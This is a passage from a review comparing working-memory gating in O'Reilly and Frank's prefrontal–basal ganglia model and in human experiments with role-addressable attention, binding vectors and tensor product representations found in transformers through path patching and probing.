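To test indirection, Kriete and colleagues used three-word sentences with an agent, a verb and a patient. Any of ten words could fill any role, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sentences. They trained each network on 200 of these until it made no more than 5% errors, then tested it on new sentences in three ways:

- **New combinations.** The network had seen every word in every role, but not in these combinations.
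- **Words never seen together.** Certain words, such as "knife" and "tire", never occurred in the same training sentence but did in the test.
- **Words in a new role.** Two of the ten words were never patients in training but were in the test.

They compared a simple recurrent network with three versions of the prefrontal model, each with more mechanisms than the last. A simple recurrent network is a standard design for processing sequences, and it feeds a copy of its previous internal state back in as input.

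| Network | Stripes | New combinations | Words never seen together | Words in a new role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | None | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Input gates only | 15 | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |
| Input and output gates | 15 | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |
| Indirection | 15 for words, 9 for roles | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |

All four networks had learned the training sentences, so their failures were failures to generalise. The differences between the networks suggest what each addition contributes. With input gates alone, each role gets its own stripes, so the network can recombine familiar pairs of word and role, but all three stored words affect the response at once. If "knife" and "tire" never occur together in training, the network can learn to treat one as evidence against the other. Output gates prevent this by letting only the requested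 word through. They don't help when a word appears in a new role, such as patient, because the stripes for that role have not learned to represent the word. Indirection does help, because the role stripes only need to learn addresses.

The comparison is fair to the simpler networks in one respect, because Kriete and colleagues chose the number of word stripes that worked best for the version with input gates only and used the same number in the other two. However, they built an important part of the indirection network by hand. Fixed connections signal to the role stripes which filler stripe has just changed, and others link each address to the matching output gate. The network also receives the role of every word as input, so it doesn't have to infer it from the sentence. It learned what to store in each stripe and when to open the gates. The simulations are good evidence that a network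 with this architecture can bind words to new roles after limited training, but they don't show how the brain would develop the pointer connections, which Kriete and colleagues think could form through long experience.

Kriete and colleagues acknowledge that their pointers are weaker than a computer's. The network can point only to stripes it has used before, and those stripes can hold only what they have learned to represent. It also can't chain pointers to any depth, as a program can. They regard these limits as an advantage because human reasoning with symbols is limited too, but they didn't compare the network's errors with people's.

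### Selecting from memory in a brain scanner

In *Corticostriatal Output Gating during Selection from Working Memory*, Chatham, Frank and Badre (2014) looked for output gating in people. According to Brown University (2014), 22 adults took part. On each trial, they saw a letter, a symbol and a number, one at a time and in an unpredictable order. The number 1 meant that only the symbol mattered, 2 that only the letter did, and 3 that both did. A final screen showed items on the left and right, and participants pressed a button for the side with the relevant item or items.

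The position of the number determines which gate can do the selecting:

| Number | Shown first | Shown last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (one item matters) | Store only the relevant item | Store both items, then select one |
| 3 (both items matter) | Store both items | Store both items |

When the number 1 or 2 comes last, participants must already have stored both items, so only an output gate can select one of them. The trials with a 3 put the same load on memory without requiring this choice, so they serve as a control.

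Participants responded much more slowly when the number came last, and slowest of all when they then had to select one item. This condition also stretched the distribution of response times, so that the slowest responses were delayed the most. Chatham and colleagues compare the overall slowing to a less direct driving route, which adds a similar amount of time to every trip, and the stretching to red lights, which add a lot to some trips and nothing to others. They measured the stretching by sorting each person's response times from fastest to slowest and calculating how steeply they rose.

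In the scanner, the researchers added a pause before the final screen and changed that screen's layout unpredictably, so participants could not prepare a button press during the pause. Brain activity at that point therefore reflected selection from memory rather than movement. A region of the prefrontal cortex just in front of the premotor areas responded more strongly to a number shown last than to one shown first, after allowing for the same difference in letters and symbols. Its activity was also more closely coupled with that of the caudate, part of the striatum, when the number came last.

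Chatham and colleagues then compared brain activity with response times across participants, for trials in which a 1 or 2 came last. These are the correlations for the left and right sides of the brain:

| Brain measure | Response time measure | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal activity | Average | −0.46 | −0.52 |
| Caudate activity | Steepness of the rise | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| Coupling between the two | Steepness of the rise | 0.45 | 0.56 |

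People with more prefrontal activity were faster overall, and those with more caudate activity had fewer unusually slow responses. Chatham and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal region holds the rule for selecting an item and the striatum operates the gate, as in O'Reilly and Frank's model. But stronger coupling went with more slow responses, so the results don't simply show that more activity in the circuit means better gating. The sample is also small for correlations between people. With 22 participants, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.10 to 0.76.

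### Response times and brain waves in the reference-back task

Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank analysed scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 30 people who did 12 blocks of 90 trials on the reference-back-2 task. They compared trials in which a gate had to change state with trials in which it did not. The input gate switches when the task changes between holding and updating, and the output gate when the relevant category changes between letters and symbols. The model also has a response gate for movements, which switches between "same" and "different".

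Each type of switch slowed responses, and the effect was much clearer for the two memory gates than for the response gate. When two gates switched at once, the delay was smaller than the sum of the separate delays, which suggests that the switches overlapped at least partly, as the model predicts. Suppose an input switch alone adds 100 milliseconds and an output switch alone adds 60. Together they would add 160 milliseconds if the brain handled them one after the other, or about 100 if it handled them entirely in parallel.

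The EEG patterns for input, output and response switches also differed from one another. They appeared in that order, but overlapped between 410 and 470 milliseconds after the stimulus. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank infer that the gates are separate mechanisms that work partly at the same time.

After a switch between letters and symbols, the two categories were also easier to tell apart in the EEG. On trials that required an update, this improvement lasted from about 180 to 450 milliseconds. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank interpret it as the output gate strengthening the selected item. But the stimulus on the screen always belonged to the selected category, so the signal may partly reflect what participants saw. The researchers excluded exact repeats of the previous stimulus, but a switch of category still changed the display more than a change of letter did.

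They also fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up gradually to a threshold. The threshold rose after a switch at any of the three gates, so participants apparently needed more evidence before they responded. O'Reilly and Frank's approach predicts this, because the basal ganglia should delay a response while old and new information compete. However, the threshold is estimated from response times and errors, which don't identify the part of the brain that sets it.

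### Are the gates in the basal ganglia?

These experiments support the idea that people control what they store separately from what they use. The evidence that the basal ganglia provide that control is weaker. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank note that they can't tell from their EEG data whether circuits between the cortex and the striatum were involved. They cite earlier brain scans that implicate the striatum in both kinds of gating, and work on Parkinson's disease, which impairs the striatum. In that work, difficulty with selective updating was the main sign of the disease's cognitive effects.

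Other scans are less clear. Chatham and colleagues found no greater average activity in the caudate when people had to select an item from memory, and they report that striatal activation was inconsistent across earlier studies of working memory. They suggest that the measured activity depends on the balance of Go and NoGo cells in each task. That is plausible, but it would make the model compatible with either an increase or no change, so average activity is a poor test of it.

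*Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* (2025) used a high-resolution scanner and the original reference-back task, which mainly tests the input gate. It found activity in the right thalamus when participants switched from holding to updating. The thalamus is part of the proposed loop, but also of many other circuits. The researchers suggest that they may have had too few trials to detect the gate opening in the basal ganglia.

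Many psychologists instead attribute the cost of switching between two remembered items to a shift in the focus of attention. If attention can handle only one process at a time, the costs of two switches should add up, but in Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank's data they did not. A more flexible form of attention could still produce the same results as an output gate. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* (2025) proposes that attention is enough for some updates but others need a gate. The striatum may also be only part of the mechanism. *A rapid theta network mechanism for flexible information encoding* (2023) used electrodes inside the skull to examine whether fast activity across the wider cortex also contributes to gating.

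Another assumption of the model is that stripes serve as separate memory addresses. The anatomical studies found the patches in monkeys, and Hazy and colleagues list the size of the brain's gating units as an open question, with possibilities from single neurons to the whole prefrontal cortex.

Indirection has the least direct support. In Chatham and colleagues' task and in reference-back-2, each item belongs to a fixed category, so a model with one stripe for letters and another for symbols could perform both tasks without pointers. A test of indirection would need to give familiar items roles they have never had, and show that one group of prefrontal neurons encodes the location of an item that another group holds.

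## Does a transformer trained on a working-memory task learn to gate by role?

The gates in O'Reilly and Frank's model are part of its design, and training only determines when they open. A standard transformer has no such gates. Traylor and colleagues, a group at Brown University that includes Frank, trained small transformers on a text version of the reference-back-2 task to see whether they would develop an equivalent.

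### Two registers in a line of text

The text version replaces the coloured frames with words. Each sequence has ten entries, and each entry consists of an instruction (store or ignore), a register (0 or 1), a symbol and an answer. The registers take the place of the two categories, and each holds one reference symbol. As in the version for people, the answer is "same" or "different", and only a "store" instruction changes the reference. Suppose that register 0 starts with symbol 4 and register 1 with symbol 3:

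| Instruction | Register | Symbol | Answer | Register 0 afterwards | Register 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 0 | 5 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Store | 1 | 3 | Same | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore | 1 | 4 | Different | 5 | 3 |
| Ignore | 0 | 5 | Same | 5 | 3 |

Both registers use the same pool of symbols, so a symbol doesn't reveal which register it belongs to.

Traylor and colleagues also calculated how well a model could score using shortcuts. About two thirds of the answers are "different", so a model that always gives this answer scores 66%. The best shortcut they tried scores 80%. It answers "same" whenever another entry stores the same symbol in the same register, even if the register no longer holds that symbol.

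### Keys as input gates and queries as output gates

The transformers had two layers with two attention heads each and no MLPs, so only attention could combine information from different tokens. Training made 60 passes over 100,000 sequences. For close study, the researchers chose a model that answered every test question correctly.

In this model's first layer, the heads gather each entry's instruction, register and symbol at the symbol's token, and 85.8% of their attention stays within the entry. In the second layer, the current symbol's token directs 70.2% of its attention to the entry that last stored something in the same register.

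Traylor and colleagues propose that building a key amounts to input gating and building a query amounts to output gating. The key determines whether later tokens can find an entry and under which register, and the query determines which of the available entries the model reads.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Let the first number in a key be 3 for "store" and −3 for "ignore", and the second 3 for register 0 and −3 for register 1. The query is (1, 1) for register 0 and (1, −1) for register 1. When the model reaches the fourth entry, the three earlier ones have these scores:

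| Earlier entry | Key | Score for register 0 | Score for register 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store, register 0, symbol 5 | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |
| Store, register 1, symbol 3 | (3, −3) | 0 | 6 |
| Ignore, register 1, symbol 4 | (−3, −3) | −6 | 0 |

The fourth entry is about register 0, so the first entry gets nearly all of the weight and the model reads symbol 5. Changing the first number of that entry's key to −3 would close its input gate, and its score would fall from 6 to 0. Changing the second number of the query would open the output gate for register 1 instead. The symbols play no part in the search, because the model copies them through the values. (The example leaves out how the model finds the latest of several symbols stored in one register.)

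### What the patches changed

The second layer's average attention fits this proposal:

| Earlier entries | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| With "store" | 86.8% |
| With "ignore" | 0.4% |
| With the same register as the current entry | 92.5% |
| With the other register | 3.3% |

These averages show where the heads attend but not why. To find out why, Traylor and colleagues used path patching from the first layer's heads to the second layer's heads. They changed one word in a sequence and let the change reach the second layer's heads only through their keys, or only through their queries. In the table, the "target entry" is the one that last stored a symbol in the relevant register.

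| Changed word | Patched part | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| "Store" becomes "ignore" in the target entry | Keys | Leaves the target entry |
| The register in the target entry | Keys | Leaves the target entry |
| The register in an older entry | Keys | Stays on the target entry |
| The register in the current entry | Queries | Moves to the entry last stored in the other register |
| The instruction or symbol in the current entry | Queries | Hardly changes |

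The three patches that should have redirected attention did so in every test example, and the answer changed accordingly. In the last row, changing the current symbol did not change where the model attended, which rules out a strategy of searching for earlier entries with the same symbol. No change to the queries made the model attend to an ignored entry.

Because each patch affected only the keys or only the queries, the results are strong evidence that keys and queries have separate functions in this model, though Traylor and colleagues had selected it for its perfect score.

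### Twenty more training runs

They then trained 20 more models with the same settings and data but different random starting weights. Five scored 100% on the test set, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. To check for gating, they repeated two of the patches on every model throughout training. One closed the input gate by changing "store" to "ignore" in the target entry's keys, and the other switched the output gate by changing the register in the query. A patch succeeded if it changed the model's answer to the correct answer for the altered sequence.

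Three of the five perfect models reached 100% on both patches less than halfway through training. None of the other 15 did so as quickly, and many failed, with success rates as low as 49%. Traylor and colleagues conclude that models with a robust gating policy tend to do better on the task, and that the others may use a more brittle strategy.

Task accuracy and the gating markers are linked, but only loosely. Two of the five perfect models showed the markers less readily than the other three, so a perfect score doesn't require a quick and clean separation of gates. The weaker models' 49% success rate under patching is also hard to interpret. The rate would be close to zero if the patch had no effect, because the answer would stay the same, and about half if the patch only scrambled the computation and left the model guessing between two answers. The weaker models therefore seem to use the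 patched connections, but not in the orderly way the gating account predicts. They might, for example, pass some information about the instruction through the values, which the patches did not change.

In many of the runs, the training loss (the model's error on its training data) fell sharply, and success on the patches rose steeply at the same time. The researchers interpret this as when the model learns to gate. The pattern resembles an earlier result by Frank and Badre, who found that networks with built-in gates did better on a hierarchical learning task once they had learned a hierarchical gating policy.

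### Training without the need for gates

In an expanded April 2026 version of the study, with Aneri Soni as joint first author, Traylor and colleagues tested whether gating depends on the task. If transformers develop gates because of their architecture, almost any version of the task should produce them. If gates are a response to the need to manage memory, they should be absent when the task doesn't require it.

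The researchers kept the transformer and changed which symbols could occur where:

| Version | Symbols | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Both registers share one pool | Input and output gating |
| Ignore-integrated | Each register has its own symbols, and some of its entries say "ignore" | Input gating only |
| Ignore-separated | Each register has its own symbols, and so does the "ignore" instruction | Neither |

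In the last version, a model can learn which symbols to ignore and which register each of the others belongs to, so it doesn't need the instruction or the register's name. Role-addressable gating developed only when it helped with the training task. The same architecture also learned the task without gating, which answers the objection that any attention pattern would look like gating when described in terms of keys and queries. Models with gates performed better and were more robust to changes in the input and the task.

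The result also complicates the comparison with people. In Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank's version for people, the two categories share no items. In this respect, it is closer to the control versions than to the standard text task. A transformer trained on an exact copy of the human task might therefore solve it without output gates, and people might too.

The expanded study comes from the same group and uses the same small architecture, so it extends the first result but doesn't replicate it independently.

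### Does an ignored symbol stay out of memory?

In the brain model, a closed input gate keeps a symbol out of the stripe, so the stripe has no record of it. In the transformer, the ignored symbol still has a key and a value, and any later token can attend to them. If a new instruction required recalling the last ignored symbol, a transformer could learn to retrieve it with a different query, but the brain model could not retrieve it from its stripes.

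The timing is a better match. The transformer computes an entry's key when it reads the entry, without access to any later question, so it makes the entry easy or hard to find at the same stage as input gating in the brain model. It is more accurate to say that an ignored symbol is hidden from the transformer's usual queries than that it is kept out of memory.

This difference can affect the answers. In standard attention, every earlier token gets some weight. Suppose one stored entry scores 6 points more than each of the ignored entries. Ten ignored entries together receive about 2% of the attention, but 250 receive 38%, even with the same individual scores.

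Traylor and colleagues did not test the mechanism's robustness in their first study, and addressed generalisation only in the expanded one. The first study cited a similar task on which transformers proved unreliable. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used sequences built from three kinds of instruction, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" does nothing, and "read" requires the digit last written. After "write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. The task resembles the reference-back task with one register and two symbols, but uses much longer sequences of 512 tokens.

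Liu and colleagues trained models on sequences in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on sequences with 98% and 10%. The transformers could appear perfect on the training mixture but made occasional errors on the other two. Training that encouraged sharper attention reduced the errors by a factor of about ten without eliminating them, and sometimes made a model attend sharply to the wrong "write". Training on the rare kinds of sequence as well helped most, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

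An LSTM, a network with built-in gates that control its stored state, performed perfectly in all 100 runs after one twentieth of the training. A two-layer transformer can in principle represent the right solution, so its difficulty is in learning it. The LSTM's gates may not explain its advantage, because it also reads a sequence one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-size state.

Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, suspected that the inability to remove irrelevant tokens completely was one of the causes. They changed attention so that any key with a score below a threshold gets no weight at all. The table gives the percentage of flip-flop sequences that four-layer transformers completed without any error:

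| Attention | Training mixture | 10% "ignore" | 98% "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no position encoding | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Standard, absolute positions | 100 | 27 | 91 |
| Standard, rotary positions | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| With the threshold | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Traylor and colleagues' models used absolute positions, as in the second row. The threshold is closer to a real gate, because a token below it has no influence on that head. But Opper and colleagues also changed how the model measures distance, counting only the tokens that pass the threshold, so removing the other tokens may not explain the whole improvement.

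Another design lets later input change earlier keys. In *PaTH Attention* (2025), each new token can shrink or reverse the part of every earlier key that lies along a direction *w*, which depends on recent input. If *w* is (1, 0), an earlier key of (3, 1) can become (0, 1), and a query that depends on the first number will no longer match that key. On the flip-flop task, a one-layer PaTH model gave the wrong digit in 0% of reads on the training mixture and 0.0001% when 98% of instructions were "ignore". The same model with rotary positions had error rates of 6.9% and 40.3%.

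### Interference in larger models and in people

Large language models also have trouble keeping irrelevant items out of a decision. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 pretrained models on the N-back task, in which the model must decide whether the current letter matches the one *N* places earlier. With *N* = 2, the models wrongly reported a match for a median of 79% of letters that had appeared one or three places earlier, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

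When the models missed a real match, their most important heads had usually attended to the right letter. Gong tried sharpening the attention of three of these heads, which hardly helped. Gong also removed half of the information about letter identity from every earlier letter except the right one. This improved the models' ability to tell matches from non-matches in 42 of 43 combinations of model and *N*, while removing random directions had no effect. So the letters that these heads gave little attention to had still affected the answer, probably through other heads.

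N-back has no "ignore" instruction, and every letter becomes relevant at some point. The fault is therefore in selecting the right item to read out, which an output gate controls. People make the same kind of error, so it doesn't set transformers apart from them.

Researchers also dispute whether attending to an item and letting it into memory are distinct in people. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes an experiment in which people identified letters while remembering those that appeared in red frames. With one letter to remember, they responded faster when they had to store the new letter than when they didn't. This suggests that attending to a letter stored it automatically, and that they then had to remove it if they didn't need it. With two letters to remember, one for each side of the screen, they responded more slowly when they had to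 store the new letter. The study concludes that people need a gate to change which item belongs to which context, but not to replace a single item. The two registers in the text task correspond to the case that needs a gate.

### A register's name as its address

"Register 0" appears in both the current entry and the entry the model has to find. A match between two copies of a word looks like retrieval by content, so the result could be less abstract than the comparison with gates suggests.

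If the stored item is the symbol, the lookup is still role-addressable, because it returns whatever the register holds. But the address is the register's name, as in the lexical mechanism that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found in longer lists. The experiments provide no evidence that the model converts the name into an abstract index such as an ordering ID.

The mechanism also partly resembles both an induction head and a lookback. As in an induction head, the match depends on a repeated word. But the model first copies the register to the symbol's token in both entries, then matches the two copies, as in a lookback. In a lookback, the copies come from a single earlier mention, while here they come from two separate occurrences of the same word.

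With only two registers, whose names never change, the model can also learn a fixed direction for each. A stricter test would use register names that were absent from training, or describe a register without naming it. In the brain model, a stripe's address is its location in the network and does not depend on any word in the input.

### Following chains of variables

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports a similar arrangement of names and values in a larger transformer. The model's task was to read a program of 16 assignments and give the value of one variable. Each assignment sets a variable to either a digit or an earlier variable. For example, after *k* = 2, *j* = *k* and *w* = *j*, it takes three steps to find that *w* is 2. The programs required up to four steps and contained other chains of assignments as distractors.

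The model had 12 layers and learned in three phases. At first it learned only to answer with a digit, and scored about 12%. Then its accuracy jumped to 56%, mainly because it often gave the digit from the first or second line. Finally it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9%. Accuracy followed the same three phases in all six training runs.

Wu and colleagues traced the digit's route by changing the digit at the start of a chain and patching in the resulting activations. When the answer was not on the first line, the digit generally moved from line to line along the chain in layers 6 to 9, then to the variable in the question, and then to the output. The same attention head handled both the second and third steps. In four-step programs, patching did not trace the digit past the second step, so its route is less clear.

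The token on the right of each assignment holds the digit and the left-hand variable's name in separate subspaces. Swapping only the digit subspace had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name subspace did in 87.08%. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the residual stream as addressable memory. In lookback terms, the variable's name is the address and the digit is the payload.

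This memory needs no input gate. No line is marked "ignore", and the model can't distinguish a distractor from a relevant line until it reaches the question, so it has to select at readout, which corresponds to output gating alone.

The model also doesn't seem to keep an up-to-date table of its variables, as a set of stripes would. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the value of every variable at the end of each line. The best probe got the whole table right in only 8.9% of cases, and it got the value right for 30.87% of the variables that had one. They conclude that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but the model processes the assignments before it sees the question, so it can't yet select those bindings. More likely, the bindings stay spread over the lines where they occur, and a probe that reads one vector can't recover them.

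Even after full training, the model usually still used the early shortcut when the answer was on the first line, copying the answer straight to the end without following the chain. The shortcut made no difference on ordinary test programs, but accuracy on these first-line cases dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. When the answer was further down, the model handled programs of 2 to 25 lines, and chains of up to 13 steps if the answer was not on the first two lines. A model can therefore score almost perfectly by combining a general mechanism with a shortcut, and some of Traylor and colleagues' best models could be doing the same.

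## Is a binding vector the same kind of address as a stripe in the brain model?

A stripe is a fixed group of neurons whose contents change. When the letter stripe in the reference-back task replaces an O with an X, its address stays the same. A binding vector has no fixed place. The model adds it to the activations at whichever token a name or country occupies, so the same vector appears at different tokens in different texts.

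A stripe in the brain model is a fixed location that can be accessed directly, whereas a binding vector is a tag on an entity's activations, which can be at any token position. To find the entity, an attention head has to compare tags by scoring its query against every earlier key. Traylor and colleagues call keys addresses analogous to stripes, but a head computes a new key for every token, while the brain model has the same stripes throughout.

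In the brain model, a stripe's location determines the role of the item it holds. Suppose one stripe holds symbol 5 for register 0 and another holds symbol 3 for register 1. If an experimenter swaps their contents, the model will return 3 for register 0. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, by contrast, swapping two countries' apparent positions hardly changed the answers, while swapping their labels reversed them.

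The indirection model of Kriete and colleagues is an intermediate case. Its role stripes hold the address of a filler stripe as a pattern of activity, which the network can store and replace like any other content. But the pattern represents a location, and the word stored there has no label. If the word moved to another filler stripe, the address would still point to the original stripe.

### The part an item plays and the pair it belongs to

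The word "role" can mean a kind of part, such as owner, container or agent, or a particular instance of that part, such as the first person's home or the second person's. In the passage about Alice and Bob, France and Thailand play the same kind of part, so only the instance distinguishes them. The binding ID marks this instance. Alice and France have the same binding ID, so it can't indicate which of them is the resident and which is the country.

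Feng and Steinhardt's formulas have a separate place for the kind, because they give entities and attributes different binding vectors:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | b_E(0), at "Alice" | b_E(1), at "Bob" |
| Attribute | b_A(0), at "France" | b_A(1), at "Thailand" |

The instance changes along each row and the kind down each column. A lookup must specify both, because ID 1 alone would match "Bob" as well as "Thailand".

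It is less certain that models use the difference between b_E and b_A for this purpose. The experiments measured only differences within a row, so a constant part of b_A could just as well be part of the country's representation. The word "Thailand" is also enough by itself to show that it is a country.

Without their order, the words in "the doctor treated the nurse" don't show who treated whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent the difference between the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on). They wrote sets of four sentences in which the same noun appeared in both roles and in both positions, so that word order could not reveal the role. They also varied the construction, for example between active and passive. A linear probe recovered the role almost perfectly from the activations of three models with 12 to 27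 billion parameters, even for pairs of nouns absent from the probe's training data.

This is good evidence that the activations encode the kind of role independently of the particular words. The evidence that models use this encoding is weaker. When Dawlah and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction for the role, two of the three models changed their reports of who did what. But the push changed the pairing of nouns and roles no more than control directions did.

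The brain models and their tasks also differ in what an address marks:

| Address | What it marks | Sense of "role" |
|---|---|---|
| Letter stripe or symbol stripe | The category of an item | Kind |
| Role stripe in the indirection model | Agent, verb or patient | Kind |
| Filler stripe in the indirection model | One of several places for a word | Closer to instance |
| Register 0 or 1 in the text task | One of two slots for the same symbols | Instance |
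| Binding ID | One of several pairs | Instance |

The closest match to a binding ID is therefore the number of a filler stripe or register, not a role such as "agent". Kriete and colleagues' network needed only roles because it processed one sentence at a time, with one agent in each. For "Bob ate steak and Ann ate soup", it would also have to record which agent goes with which patient. It had three stripes for each role, so it had room for a second agent, but its task didn't require it to learn these pairings.

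### Adding a label and multiplying by a role

Smolensky (1990) proposed the tensor product representation in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. In this representation, each number in a grid of fillers and roles is the activity of one network unit, called a binding unit.

A stripe resembles a special case of this scheme. If each role vector has a single active unit, multiplication copies the filler into the units reserved for that role and leaves the others at zero. Smolensky calls this a role register, and the columns for "Alice's home" and "Bob's home" in the earlier grid are examples. With role vectors such as (1, 1) and (1, −1), every binding unit helps store both countries, so no part of the network is reserved for Bob. An address in a tensor product can therefore be a place, as in the brain model, or a pattern spread over many units, like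 a binding vector.

However, a language model adds its binding vectors to the content instead of multiplying by them. The consequences show up if all the pairs have to share one vector. In the earlier example with invented numbers, France is (3, 1), Thailand is (2, 5), and the labels for the first and second pairs are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The table compares the totals for the two possible passages:

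| | Alice in France, Bob in Thailand | Alice in Thailand, Bob in France |
|---|---|---|
| First country plus its label | (4, 1) | (3, 5) |
| Second country plus its label | (2, 7) | (3, 3) |
| Sum of the labelled countries | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| Sum of the products, row by row | (3, 4), (1, 10) | (2, 6), (5, 2) |

With addition, swapping the countries leaves the total unchanged, so no later computation could recover who lives where. This happens with any numbers, because the total is the sum of all the countries plus the sum of all the labels. Including the names would not help, since they add the same amount in both passages. Multiplication gives the two passages different totals, and multiplying the first grid by (0, 0.5) returns (2, 5), which is Thailand, the country in the second pair.

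Additive labels therefore depend on the pairs occupying separate tokens. The vector at "Thailand" contains Thailand and its own label but not France's, so the model can match each label to its country. This conclusion is an inference from the formulas, not an experimental result, and it applies only to a plain sum. If a layer squared every number before adding, the two pairings would give different totals, (20, 50) and (18, 34), because the square of a sum includes the product of its parts.

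Multiplication also fails if the roles mark only the kind of item. Smolensky points out that with the roles "first letter" and "second letter", storing the strings *ab* and *cd* together gives the same total as storing *ad* and *cb*. Likewise, multiplying both people by "resident" and both countries by "country" would give the same total for both passages. Smolensky's remedy is to define each role by the neighbouring item, so that *a* has the role "before *b*". "Alice's home" is such a role, because it identifies the other member of the pair.

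For single tokens, Feng and Steinhardt's label swaps suggest that models attach labels by addition rather than multiplication. If models multiplied, changing a country's label from the first to the second would require a different adjustment for each country, but one averaged adjustment worked almost every time. This isn't conclusive, because the vectors for different countries probably have much in common, so an averaged adjustment could be close enough even if models multiplied.

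### How attention combines labels and contents

Even if labels and contents are only added together, an attention head can use one to select the other because it computes keys and values separately. In a small example, each activation has four numbers, with the country in the first two and the label in the last two. France is (3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (3, 1, 1, 0), and Thailand is (2, 5, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 2) = (2, 5, 0, 2). If the head's keys keep only the label and its values keep only the country, the head can use a label to select its country.

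A question about Bob produces the query (0, 1), which scores 0 against France's key and 2 against Thailand's. If the head used these scores directly as weights, it would return 0 × (3, 1) + 2 × (2, 5) = (4, 10), which is Thailand doubled. Multiplying the tensor product grid from the table, with rows (3, 4) and (1, 10), by the same query also gives (4, 10). The results match because

Σᵢ *v*ᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *q*) = (Σᵢ *v*ᵢ ⊗ *k*ᵢ) *q*

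The left side is attention with the scores as weights. The right side retrieves a filler from a tensor product, with keys as roles and values as fillers. The model doesn't need to multiply labels and contents when it stores them, because the attention head does so when it reads them.

*Attention as Binding* (2025) also proposes reading keys as roles and values as fillers, with attention weights measuring how strongly a query matches each role. According to the paper, the approximation works best when the keys are nearly orthogonal and attention is concentrated on a few tokens.

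Unlike the formula, real attention heads first turn the scores into weights with an exponential. Smolensky calculated how much of a wrong filler leaks into the result when the network uses a role vector as its own cue. If two role vectors have equal length and are 60 degrees apart, the wrong filler is half as strong as the right one. An attention head with scores of 8 and 4 for the same two items would give the wrong one a weight of about 2%. But with the exponential, a single grid can no longer replace the separate tokens.

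### Sentences packed into one vector

If plain addition can't keep pairs apart within one vector, a model that packs a whole sentence into one vector must combine the pairs another way. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied such vectors in seven language models, including GPT-2-XL and Gemma-3-27b. The vectors were the activations at the full stop after sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", where the model has read the whole sentence.

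McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from this one vector. For sentences of this form, its reconstructions were always correct at every layer they tested. The network must therefore have distinguished "The captain helped the baker" from "The baker helped the captain", which would be impossible if the vector were a plain sum of words and labels. The reconstructions were still perfect when the researchers replaced the vector with a tensor product fitted to it, with subject, verb and object as the roles.

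The reconstructing network was not part of the language model, so these results don't show that the model uses what the full stop encodes. To test for that kind of use, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20b's activations with fitted versions across all its layers while it did arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks. Its behaviour stayed largely the same. They could also edit a sentence by changing a word's role. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", a network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

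A good fit of this kind is compatible with additive labels at single tokens. McCoy and colleagues apply a linear transformation to their tensor products. If the filler and role vectors each include a constant 1, their tensor product contains each vector on its own as well as the products of their entries. The transformation can then keep just the two vectors and add them, so a label added to a word is a special case of the fitted formula. Only vectors that combine several filler-role pairs can distinguish the two hypotheses.

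For the same reason, another of Zhang and McCoy's results is less informative about multiplication than it may seem. They used fitted tensor products to calculate the effect of replacing a sentence's subject, without running the model on the sentence containing the new subject. In three models, patching in the calculated activations gave almost the same results as ordinary activation patching, with correlations above 0.999. But the patch changed one word and kept its role, and in that case a fixed adjustment is possible under both addition and multiplication.

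The roles in these packed vectors also differ from "agent" and "patient". For sentences with more varied grammar, McCoy and colleagues got a better fit by defining each word's role by its distance from the start and end of the sentence than by defining it by grammatical function. The activation at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order. Dawlah and colleagues' probe could still identify agents when word order gave no clue, so the activations may hold both types of role, with order having more influence at the full stop.

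### New words, new addresses and new tasks

Separating roles from fillers should help a system handle new combinations of the two. With pointers, what the network learns about a word applies in every role, because all roles share the same filler stripes. Additive labels have a similar advantage, since the part of the vector that represents France is the same under every label.

| What is new | Stripes with pointers | Binding vectors |
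|---|---|---|
| A word in a role | Worked for familiar words that had never filled the role | Label swaps worked with many different names and countries |
| An address | Only stripes that the network has used before | Many mixtures of known labels also worked |
| A task | Not tested | Labels from one task often worked in another |

The evidence in the first row is stronger for the brain model, because Kriete and colleagues controlled which words the network had seen in each role. A large language model has probably met every common name and country in many roles, so its success with a new pair is less impressive. In a similar-looking test, McCoy and colleagues fitted tensor products to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the fitted products still predicted the activations for sentences in which it was. But they withheld those sentences only from the fitting, not from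 the language model's training. The result shows that the model combines words and roles systematically, but not how much experience it needed to learn to do so.

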